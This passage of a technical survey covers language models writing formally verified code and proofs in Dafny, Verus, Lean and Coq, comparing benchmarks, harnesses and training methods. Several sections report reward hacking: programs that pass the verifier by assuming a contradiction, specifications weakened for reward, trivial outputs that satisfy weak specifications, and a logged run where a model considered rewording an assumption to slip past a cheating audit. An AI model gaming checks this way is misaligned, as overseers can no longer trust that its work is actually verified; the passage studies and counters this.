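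Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that using identical contracts in all three languages may put Lean at a disadvantage. The dynamic programming tasks define the right answer as the best among all possible solutions, whereas a Lean programmer might prefer a recursive definition that suits a proof by induction.

Each cell below gives the percentage of programs that passed the verifier, followed by the percentage that also passed a filter that rejects programs using the wrong algorithm. The open-weight models in the last four rows had ten separate runs, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded.

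| Model | Runs × rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 41.6 → 30.5 | 7.8 → 6.5 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 32.5 → 29.9 | 13.0 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |
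| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 35.1 → 33.8 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.2 → 5.2 |
| Devstral-2-123B | 10 × 15 | 33.8 → 18.2 | 14.3 → 13.0 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

Every model scored much higher in Dafny than in Verus or Lean. The order of Verus and Lean again varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash scored three times as high in Verus as in Lean, GPT-5.3 Codex scored the same in both after the filter, and GPT-OSS-120B scored higher in Lean.

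The filter is a language model that reads each verified program and judges whether it implements the algorithm named in the task. It is needed because a specification for sorting accepts both bubble sort and merge sort. In Dafny it removed 12 of Gemini 3 Flash's 43 verified programs, and in Lean it removed 9 of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18. Some of the rejected programs cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others implemented something simpler, such as a union-find structure (which tracks which items belong to the same group) without the path compression that makes it fast. These simpler programs are correct, so they count as failures only if the user needs the speed. The filter can also misjudge a program, which affects the filtered score but not the verifier's.

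Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over 15 rounds of repair in Dafny and Verus, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. For GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds of repair often did worse than the same number of fresh samples. Zhao and colleagues compared repair with fresh sampling only on that model, so their results don't show whether repair beats fresh sampling for Gemini.

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a Verus benchmark of competition problems, provides evidence on stronger models. Models were given finished code and specifications for 200 problems and asked for the proofs. GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with ten independent samples and 48.5% with ten rounds of repair. Repair also helped DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, but made almost no difference to Qwen 3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash, which solved under 5% either way. How much repair helps seems to depend on how capable the model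 is, and open-weight models can benefit too.

### Causes of the gap

Gemini 3 Flash's errors on AlgoVeri changed differently in each language as repair went on. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds, and most of the remaining failures were in the proof itself. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In Lean, the model invented lemmas and often failed to apply real ones correctly.

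The solver is probably the largest reason the scores differ. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) shows how much of the proof the solver handles in a 34-line Verus program that replaces the last element of one list with all the elements of another. The programmer has to write only two sets of loop invariants and one assertion, but the proof by Z3, the solver, is 10,003 lines long. About 82% of those lines are trivial, such as a step showing that a term equals itself. When Xie and Wang had a language model translate the substantive reasoning back into Verus, it came to 82 extra lines.

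Without a solver, a Lean writer has to supply that kind of reasoning. Tactics handle many routine steps, so the burden is probably closer to the 82 lines than to the 10,003. But automation was not enough for the hardest graph algorithms in AlgoVeri, where scores were close to zero in all three languages.

Verus trails Dafny partly because of its syntax. Solver automation can't explain the gap, since both use Z3. Verus extends Rust through macros, and a program has to satisfy both Rust's rules and the verifier's. Xie and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they asked models for code without a proof. GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust for 97.5% of problems when given an ordinary description, but for only 77.4% when given just the Verus specification. Models often copied the specification-only types `int` and `nat` into executable code.

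Overflow checks and memory rules add to the work in Verus. Rust's ownership rules reduce the reasoning the solver has to do, but the model must write code that the Rust compiler accepts, whereas Dafny manages memory automatically.

The amount of public code also matters, though scores don't simply follow it. Breen and colleagues searched GitHub in June 2026 and found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files, a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. This gap could explain why models are worse at Dafny than at Python, but it can't by itself explain why they do better in Dafny than in Verus and Lean. Verus is newer than Dafny, and Zhao and colleagues think the shortage of Verus examples makes its syntax even harder for models. For Lean, *A benchmark for vericoding* suggests that models have trained mainly on mathematical proofs, which differ from proofs about programs.

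Some of Lean's low scores may have come from how researchers ran the tests. A person writing a Lean proof sees the remaining goals after every step. The harness in *A benchmark for vericoding* showed them to the model only after a complete submission, which meant at most five times on most tasks.

Dafny's higher scores don't settle which language people should use. Zhao and colleagues argue for continuing work on all three languages, citing Lean's smaller trusted base and Verus's ability to verify efficient low-level code.

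### Scores from newer models

Lean scores depended heavily on the test setup. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reruns 423 of the Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark. With the original harness and reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 a year earlier. A new harness let the model reason before answering, kept its earlier attempts in the conversation and gave it a tool for searching Lean's library. With this harness, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50.

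The new harness changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the result which change helped most. GPT-5.4 made about five searches for every submission, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Lean models struggle to find real lemmas. The choice of model still mattered, since Gemini 3 Flash reached only 38.1% after 50 calls. On the 172 tasks from VerifiedCogen, a Verus benchmark, GPT-5.4 alone solved 96.5% in Lean, while nine models together had solved 95.9% of the Dafny versions in 2025.

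These scores are for writing both the code and its proof. A proof-only task isn't necessarily easier, because the model can't choose an implementation that is easy to verify.

VeriContest tests the stages separately. Its 1,006 problems come from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, and the median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof. In May 2026, with one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 had the best score for proofs and for the whole process:

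| Task in VeriContest | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Code from a description | 97.5% |
| Specification from a description | 57.2% |
| Proof, given code and specification | 13.8% |
| All three from a description | 6.8% |

By October the proof task was nearly solved. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prove the resulting theorems. It proved all 1,325, covering the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. They also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of them within ten rounds, 18 on the first attempt.

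On this evidence, the choice between Verus and Lean hardly affects whether a leading model of late 2026 can prove a competition program correct. The comparison isn't exact, because in Lean the model had tools, worked examples and access to proofs it had already completed, and could test drafts freely between official checks, while in Verus it had only the code, the specification and the verifier's feedback. But reference proofs in Verus had been public since May, so the model may have seen some in training.

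One problem in the set is to reverse the digits of an integer, returning 0 if the result doesn't fit into 32 bits. The loop moves digits one at a time from the number being read, `cur`, to the result, `res`. The Lean proof's main invariant is that continuing from the current values of `cur` and `res` leads to the expected answer. The Verus reference proof uses essentially the same invariant, plus an upper bound on `res`. Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes, without access to the Verus proof during the run. The central idea carries over between the languages, and a strong model can now write out the extra steps in Lean quickly.

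Results on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, show why proof-only scores and combined scores shouldn't be ranked together. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports proof-only tests on the 183 tasks with correct specifications. Numina-Lean-Agent, a harness built around Claude Code, proved 159 of them, and Claude Code with a simpler set of Lean tools proved 136. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that a later system, EasyProver, proved or refuted each of the 189 tasks, but proved only about half of a sample from AEGIS, a newer set of tasks.

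Scores are not consistently lower when models write the code as well as the proof. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), which develops the two together, reports solving 176 of 189 tasks, compared with 149 for Claude Code and 136 for OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4 solved 182 (96.3%) in the 50-call harness described above.

*P³* (2026) adds a required method or speed to each task to rule out impractically slow programs, such as ones whose running time grows exponentially. Under this requirement, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 72.0% of Verina, and an approach that plans the program and its proof together raised this to 77.2%.

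The newest AlgoVeri scores suggest that Dafny has kept its lead when models write both parts:

| AlgoVeri track | System | Solved | Required algorithm or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* | 84.4% | No |
| Lean | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain agent | 35.1% | Yes |
| Lean | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with *P³* | 40.3% | Yes |

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* compares its 65 solved problems with Gemini 3 Flash's 31, but the 31 excludes programs that failed the filter for the wrong algorithm. The 65 includes every program that Dafny accepts, so the comparable figure for Gemini 3 Flash is 43. This difference in filtering also exaggerates the gap between Dafny and Lean in the table. If the filter cut the Dafny score by as much as it cut Gemini 3 Flash's, about 69% would remain, still well above Lean's 40%. The harnesses also differ, and neither of these newer results covers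 Verus. Measuring the remaining gap would require running one model from late 2026 on all three AlgoVeri tracks with the same tools and filter.

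## What general models achieve without added proof training

Many of the highest recent scores came from general models, which companies build for broad use, including coding. Researchers who tested these models usually gave them tools and feedback but no further training on proofs. The results could mean that skill at proofs comes from general reasoning and coding ability. But the companies may already train their general models on proofs, and the tools and feedback may account for much of the performance.

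### An early trial at Galois

In 2025, Mike Dodds, a researcher at the formal-methods company Galois, installed specialized provers from a couple of recent papers to help him with Lean, but none of them really helped. He describes the test in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* and calls it very unsystematic. He thinks the provers didn't help because they could only try to prove one stated theorem at a time, which was a small part of his work. He also had to choose concepts, express them in Lean, split large theorems into lemmas and find out why Lean had rejected something.

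In one case he wanted to prove that a function was associative and found that it wasn't, because of the data type he had chosen. No prover could have proved the theorem as it stood. Fixing the problem required switching to a different type and rewriting several definitions and proofs.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, made that change on its second attempt, under close supervision. It can read and edit files, run Lean and respond to the errors. Dodds was using it to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. He directed the work and wrote almost no Lean himself. When he published his account, he was about halfway through his plan, with 2,535 lines of Lean.

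Dodds still thought he would have been faster working by hand. The agent occasionally misunderstood a concept without causing an error in Lean, then wrote the misunderstanding into comments and relied on them later. Dodds needed his expertise to untangle the result.

### Claude Code on the Iris proofs

By July 2026, a coding agent could work through a large body of proofs unsupervised. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, on Iris, a Coq library for proving facts about concurrent programs whose threads share memory. Proving a single lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days. Kan and colleagues deleted the existing proofs, kept the statements and asked the agent for new proofs.

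The Aria system proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules. It also proved all 217 lemmas it attempted from RustBelt, a project that uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library.

Earlier systems for Coq mostly fixed the method in advance. Some predicted one tactic at a time and searched through possible sequences, while others always split a goal into subgoals or repaired failed proofs by set rules. Aria leaves these choices to the agent, which often began by finding a similar lemma and adapting its proof. Coq checks the file after each turn. If a step fails, the agent receives the line, the error message and the unproved goal, and it can retry up to 30 times. The harness stops any tactic after five minutes. It also rejects unfinished proofs, new axioms, and files in which a target lemma has changed or disappeared.

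The agent proved 79% of the Iris lemmas on its first attempt. One lemma needed 28 retries, and the whole run took about 380 hours of model time.

Kan and colleagues conclude that the fixed strategies were unnecessary and held the models back. They list eight earlier systems that proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted, but those systems used older models and mostly faced different theorems. The closest comparison is on reglang, a Coq library about regular languages, where earlier language-model provers had proved about one lemma in eight and Aria proved all 318. Even there, Aria differed in both model and method, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The list doesn't compare general models with specialized ones either, because COPRA, which proved 48%, also relied on a general model.

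A smaller but more informative test kept the harness fixed and changed the model. Opus 4.7 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 both proved all 40 Iris lemmas in a set with short proofs. Opus succeeded on its first attempt 72.5% of the time and Kimi 55%, and Kimi took about seven times as long. The models differed more on lemmas whose proofs ran beyond about fifty lines, where Kimi often failed after all 30 retries, whereas Opus could write proofs of more than 200 lines.

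### EasyProver

EasyProver, which researchers at Amazon Web Services describe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, runs Claude Fable 5 without further training and uses no separately trained model to guide its search. Many copies of the model can work on one proof without filling any single copy's context.

In EasyProver, an agent that receives a theorem can start sub-agents and give each one a lemma or a different strategy. Each sub-agent has an empty context, its own copy of the project and the same tools, so it can start further sub-agents. A sub-agent might take dozens of steps to prove a lemma, but it then returns only the lemma. If it doesn't find a proof, it can return a counterexample or a partial finding. The parent agent reads results as they arrive and decides which approaches to continue, whereas VerMCTS used a formula to decide.

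Agents can also try several tactics on the same goal at once. The tool that runs them returns only a tactic that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while the record of all the trials was about 30,000.

EasyProver freezes the theorem's statement and everything before it, so its agents can change only the proof. Lean Comparator, a program independent of the agents, then does the final check. It compiles the file and accepts it only if the proof has no gaps and uses only permitted axioms. Because a benchmark can contain false statements, a task also counts as resolved if EasyProver proves the statement's negation.

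EasyProver solved 669 of the 672 university competition mathematics problems in PutnamBench. On NTP4VC, a set of proof obligations from existing verification projects, it resolved 597 of 600, proving 588 and refuting nine. It also resolved all 189 Verina tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks. Its score was lower on CLEVER, at 113 of the 143 tasks that could be translated to the researchers' version of Lean, though many of CLEVER's specifications contain errors.

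In all of these tests the theorem is fixed in advance, so the model writes only the proof and not the program. This is one reason the perfect AlgoVeri score is so far above the 40% that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached in Lean when it had to write both.

### Harder tasks from Rust programs

Because so little was left to solve on these benchmarks, the AWS researchers built a harder one, AEGIS, from problems on the programming site LeetCode. An agent writes a solution in Rust, and the tool Aeneas translates it into Lean. The two versions must give the same outputs on a set of tests. Another agent then writes statements about the Lean program, for example that it always finishes without an error or that its answer is correct. This produced 2,045 programs and 11,533 candidate statements.

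The programs are short, but the translation makes every possible failure explicit, so even a modest claim can need a long proof. For instance, reading an array element becomes an operation that can fail if the index is out of range.

One program splits an array into the values at even and odd positions, sorts each group and interleaves them again. The proof only has to show that the program finishes without an error and that the output is as long as the input, not that either group is sorted. It still has to cover all six loops, because the program would fail if any of them read outside a list.

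The main invariant is that after i positions, the even group has (i + 1)/2 elements and the odd group has i/2, both rounded down. After five positions, for example, the even group holds the values from positions 0, 2 and 4, and the odd group holds those from 1 and 3. The proof must show that sorting preserves these lengths, so that the last loop never runs past the end of either group. The Rust program has 67 lines, its Lean translation 281, and the file with EasyProver's proof 336.

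EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. It left almost all the rest unresolved, including a claim that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always finishes without an error. The success rate was 67% for programs from easy problems and 38% for those from hard problems. By type of statement, it ranged from 84% for edge cases to 31% for explicit contracts.

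Some of the unresolved statements may be false, since the agent that wrote them could make mistakes. The time limit probably mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 got a perfect score on the VeriContest programs, which Serbanuta and colleagues had also translated from Rust into Lean. But the model, the translation and the specifications all differed from those used for AEGIS, so the comparison doesn't show what made AEGIS harder.

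### Comparisons with specialized provers

Sosso, Arora and Spitters compared general agents with specialized provers in preliminary experiments for *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. Each prover received a correct specification and implementation and had to supply the proof. The two general agents used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Prover | Type | CLEVER (32 tasks) | Verina (183 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Code with extended tools | 32 | 159 |
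| Claude Code | General agent with Lean tools | 31 | 136 |
| Aristotle | Specialized system with search | 28 | 132 |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | Specialized model, whole proofs | 7 | 34 |
| `grind` | Lean tactic, no language model | 5 | 33 |

Kimina-Prover had led open models of its kind on a benchmark of competition mathematics, yet here it barely beat a built-in Lean tactic. However, it had to write a single proof with no feedback, while Claude Code had three attempts at each problem and could read Lean's errors and revise during each one. Sosso and colleagues attribute the agents' lead largely to their access to feedback, and they expect that models like Kimina-Prover might do much better with it.

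Aristotle is a fairer test of specialization because the company Harmonic built it for formal proofs and it tracks the state of the proof as it searches. It came within four problems of Claude Code on Verina. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Harmonic reported in 2025 that it had resolved 183 of the 189 Verina tasks, so a specialized system had solved nearly all of that benchmark before EasyProver did.

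When neither kind of model had an elaborate harness, specialized provers were slightly ahead on program proofs. The AWS researchers collected these results from earlier studies. Each range covers several models:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | General models | Specialized provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 128 | 10.6–19.6% | 15.9–24.3% |
| CLEVER | 128 | 11.2–23.6% | 23.0–25.5% |
| AlgoVeri | 128 | 5.2–18.2% | 19.5–23.4% |
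| NTP4VC | 8 | 0–1.7% | 2.2–3.0% |

On AMBER, however, general models did slightly better than specialized provers. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) introduces this benchmark of 200 problems in applied mathematics. Many of its problems require a definition and then a proof about it, which resembles writing a program and then verifying it. For example, a model may have to define the point x = A⁻¹b and then prove that it minimizes a quadratic function. With 16 attempts per problem, three general models solved 12, 12 and 9 problems, and two specialized provers solved 8 each. No model solved any of the 100 hard problems.

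Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to "tactical overfitting". They say heavy training on proofs teaches a model to treat every task as a theorem, so it skips the definition or tries to produce it with proof tactics. This is plausible and fits Dodds's complaint that specialized provers handled only one part of the job. But a lead of one to four problems out of 200 is too small to establish their explanation.

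On NTP4VC, specialized and general models had both scored 3% or below. EasyProver resolved 99.5%, and AWS didn't train a prover to achieve this. So the specialized models' small lead on program proofs also doesn't explain EasyProver's scores.

### Proof data in general training

"Off-the-shelf" means only that the AWS researchers did not train Fable 5 further. Anthropic may already have trained it on formal proofs. AI companies have a good reason to include such proofs in general training, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful answers and Lean can check any number of attempts automatically.

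The companies disclose little about whether their general models were trained on proofs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "theorem-proving data" among the data that the model's reinforcement learning can use. The phrase could refer to Lean proofs, ordinary written proofs or both. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the three general models in the AMBER comparison, so that comparison may not have been between models with and without proof training.

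Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the training data as a mix of public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, any of which could include Lean proofs. Dodds credited Claude Code's success to general abilities such as planning, splitting up tasks and software engineering, but he also thought Anthropic had probably trained its models on Lean mathematics benchmarks. On Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's forum, a user pointed out that Anthropic tested Claude 4 on Lean and suggested that this probably explained its improvement. Dodds and the forum user were both guessing from outside Anthropic, and testing a model on Lean doesn't show that it was trained on Lean.

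The results from AWS and Kan et al. suggest that a team can get very good machine-checked proofs without training a model itself. They don't show that a model would be equally good if its developer had left formal proofs out of its training. Testing that directly would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them without formal proofs, and comparing how well they verify programs. Neither group could do this because both used finished commercial models.

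### How much the harness and compute contribute

The AWS researchers did not test EasyProver's parts separately or run Fable 5 with only ordinary Lean tools, so it is unclear how much of EasyProver's scores is due to the model and how much to the harness. Each run counts as a single attempt, but the hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents in one run, far more computation than an ordinary model uses to write one proof.

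Other experiments show that the harness can have a very large effect. With the new harness in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, GPT-5.4 went from solving about a quarter of the Lean tasks to solving nearly all of them. In Sosso and colleagues' comparison, Numina-Lean-Agent proved 23 more Verina tasks than Claude Code alone, helped by better library search and tools for working out an informal proof.

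Some of these tools correct specific weaknesses. Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 errors by the general model DeepSeek-R1 and found that 47% came from citing Lean theorems or definitions that don't exist. Library search helps prevent these errors. Dodds found Claude Code noticeably better at proofs after he gave it a tool for inspecting the proof state and searching the code.

The choice of model still matters with a good harness. Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than half of the tasks in the harness in which GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of them, and Kimi K2.6 failed on long Iris proofs that Opus 4.7 completed in the same system. Using such a harness well requires interpreting errors, choosing lemmas and abandoning failing approaches. Ordinary programming also requires these skills, which is probably the best argument that general ability drives much of the progress.

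### Benchmarks in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data included the test problems. Lean would still accept only correct proofs, but the score would be weaker evidence of how the model handles new problems. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's training cutoff, and the AWS researchers can't rule out that its training data included informal solutions to some of the competition problems. The AEGIS statements were new, although they were based on public LeetCode problems. EasyProver scored lower on AEGIS, but those tasks were also harder, so the lower score isn't evidence of memorization.

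The original Iris proofs were public too. Kan and colleagues cut off the agent's access to the internet and to the project's history so that it could not look the proofs up, but it could still have memorized them in training. They report that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial one-line cases. As a further check, they chose 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean, so there were no Lean proofs to memorize, although the model could have seen Coq proofs of the corresponding results. Claude Code proved all 72, 90% of them on the first attempt.

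Sosso and colleagues had a better control for whether a model had seen CLEVER in training. They ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on 16 randomly chosen problems with the same prompts and tools. OpenAI gives GPT-5.1 a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and CLEVER first appeared in February 2025. GPT-5.4 completed 52 of 80 proof tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 31. GPT-5.1 still produced a valid specification and an implementation with a proof for 11 of the 16 problems, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4.

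GPT-5.1 therefore did most of this work without having seen the benchmark. The gap between the two models could come from greater ability, more proof data or exposure to CLEVER. Exposure probably explains little of it, because CLEVER's public files contain complete correctness proofs for only four of its 161 problems. Both models could have seen the Python exercises that CLEVER is based on, which have been public since 2021.

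## What specialized training adds

Studies of specialized models are easier to interpret than scores from general models with undisclosed training data, because researchers start from a published model, train it on proofs or verified programs, and test it before and after. The studies below all start from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight general models.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic programs

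In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce finished examples. This takes thousands of verified programs, but people have published few in Dafny. *ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore used language models to write them, starting from 12,800 programming-contest problems with Python solutions and tests. For each problem, a model first wrote a Dafny specification and test cases, and then the code and proof. While writing the code and proof, it could add postconditions, but it could not remove any or change the preconditions.

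Bakšys and colleagues found that postconditions grew weaker as the model corrected errors in them, and they used the test cases to catch this. For example, a program that decides whether a string is a palindrome should return true for "aba". Dafny first tried to prove that this input and output satisfy the postconditions. If it failed, the specification might be ruling out a correct answer. A model then changed the output to false, and Dafny tried again. If this proof succeeded, the specification was too weak, because it accepted a wrong answer.

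This process produced 2,751 verified programs. Bakšys and colleagues turned each one into several exercises, such as writing the code from the specification or repairing a failed proof, which gave them about 19,000 training examples in total. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen 2.5 7B Coder's score on DafnyBench from 32.4% to 56.9%. Its score on DafnySynthesis, where the model writes verified programs from scratch, rose from 15.8% to 65.8%.

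These are large gains, but the model started from a low level and its training examples came from other language models. The training may mostly have passed on skills those models already had. The same may be true of Banerjee and colleagues' two fine-tuned models, which learned from larger models' attempts.

### Rewards from the verifier

Reinforcement learning can use tasks that have no finished solution. The model writes several attempts at each task, the verifier checks them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model can discover solutions that nobody showed it, but it will also learn any shortcut that earns the reward.

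In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications and annotations to finished Dafny code. Training began with 3,000 programs whose specifications were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then moved to 4,500 more, where the models were rewarded for output that compiled and verified. More of the output verified as training went on, but the specifications got weaker because the models left out clauses that Dafny couldn't prove.

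Yan and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. To earn it, a specification must pass two checks in Dafny:

```
reference precondition implies new precondition

reference precondition implies
    (new postcondition implies reference postcondition)
```

The first check tests whether the new specification allows every input the reference allows. The second tests whether its postconditions imply the reference's. For the linear search in the first section, the code would verify against a specification with only the range postcondition, but that specification would fail the second check because it doesn't imply that the key is at the returned position.

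After reinforcement learning, the 14B model produced outputs that verified for 14.0% of 300 programs that each chain several functions together, with one attempt per program. The rate was 8.3% after fine-tuning alone and 2.7% for Claude. Only 7.7% of the model's outputs had a specification as strong as the reference, up from 4.7% after fine-tuning alone. In another test, for about 8% of programs, at least one of 128 outputs generated after reinforcement learning contained a meaningful postcondition that appeared neither in the training data nor in 128 outputs from the fine-tuned model.

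Even a specification that the model can't change may be too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems with fixed Dafny specifications. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some specifications allowed trivial solutions. One problem's only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

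To remove such tasks, the thesis used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark and kept 1,149. A new training run on the remaining tasks reached a peak held-out reward of 0.247 but ended at 0.097.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward teaches little

Filtering made the reward more honest, but it left the model with less to learn from. This follows from how the training compares attempts. Both studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

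```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a program receives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and one of eight attempts passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

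If each of K attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

```
1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K
```

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is over 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and about 8% when p is 0.01. A hard task therefore gives the model almost no guidance until it can already solve the task fairly often. A pass-or-fail reward also gives 0 both to a proof that lacks one invariant and to a program that doesn't compile.

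In the thesis's next experiment, the model had up to four attempts at each task and saw Dafny's errors after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it verified rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The abstract reports a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the final reward of the earlier 7B model, and the new run started from the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The abstract's comparison therefore can't show how much the feedback helped.

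Much of the early improvement was in formatting. The share of answers that weren't valid JSON, the required format, fell from about 70% at the start to 1–2% by the end. The model hardly learned to repair its programs. Of 90 successes logged on held-out tasks, 87 came on the first attempt.

### Partial credit for proof obligations

Ma and colleagues get a more informative reward from the same verifiers. When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it couldn't prove, so the program can earn credit for the rest. Before training, they count how many obligations each task has in each of the five categories listed in the first section. If category c has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, the program's score for that category is

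```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
```

The obligation ratio is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task contains:

```
Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c
```

The weights depend on the task. Code generation puts the most weight on postconditions, and annotation repair puts the most on loop invariants:

| | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
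| Code generation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

For example, suppose a code generation task has three postcondition obligations, some safety and termination obligations, and no others. A program fails one of the three postconditions and satisfies everything else. Its obligation ratio is

```
Ω = (1.0 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.25)
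  = 1.417 / 1.75
  ≈ 0.81
```

A pass-or-fail reward would give this program 0. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as the loop invariant `true`.

For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also check whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove the annotations in a hidden reference proof. They insert each reference annotation as an assertion, which the verifier must prove. If they inserted it as a loop invariant, it would help prove itself, because the verifier may assume an invariant at the start of a pass through the loop while checking that the pass preserves it. In DafnyBench, the verifier could prove about two thirds of the reference annotations without the model's annotations, so proving them earned no credit. This left most DafnyBench tasks without any hidden checks.

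The full score adds a bonus for a complete proof and penalties for cheating:

```
s = Ω − 1.0 × [specification altered]
      − 3.0 × [something assumed instead of proved]
      + 2.0 × [verified without cheating]
```

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With a penalty of 1.5 for never submitting anything, this produces the following ranking:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
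| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed what it should have proved | −2 or lower |

The program in the example scores 0.81 and would score 3 with a complete proof. Deleting the unproved postcondition would limit the score to at most 0, and assuming it would limit the score to at most −2. The penalty for not submitting exists because, without it, models that usually failed began to end their attempts without submitting during the first twenty steps of training.

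At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit for cheating, depending on the model. The rate later fell almost to zero for the largest model. The audit finds forbidden assumptions by searching for constructs on a list, so it could miss one that isn't listed. In one logged run, the specification was impossible to satisfy, and the model added the missing fact as an assumption. After losing points for this, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

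### What the partial-credit reward achieved

Ma and colleagues compared training methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using DafnyBench programs held out from training. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
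| Partial-credit reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning made this model worse, although it had greatly improved the 7B model in ATLAS, possibly because the ATLAS training examples included repairs. Ma and colleagues used only finished solutions, which don't show a model what to do after a failure. Their model was also much stronger before fine-tuning, so it had less to gain from imitation.

A partial-credit reward beat a pass-or-fail reward by 22.5 points on code generation but by only 1.5 on annotation repair. Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage of partial credit to groups in which every attempt fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks, yet partial credit helped much more on code generation.

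SWE-Proof, whose programs are based on real Python projects, gives stronger evidence that a model can learn from partial credit. Before training, the 35B model verified only 3.1% of held-out programs on annotation repair, so nearly all of the early reward had to come from partial proofs. After training, it verified 68.8%. There was no pass-or-fail run on SWE-Proof for comparison.

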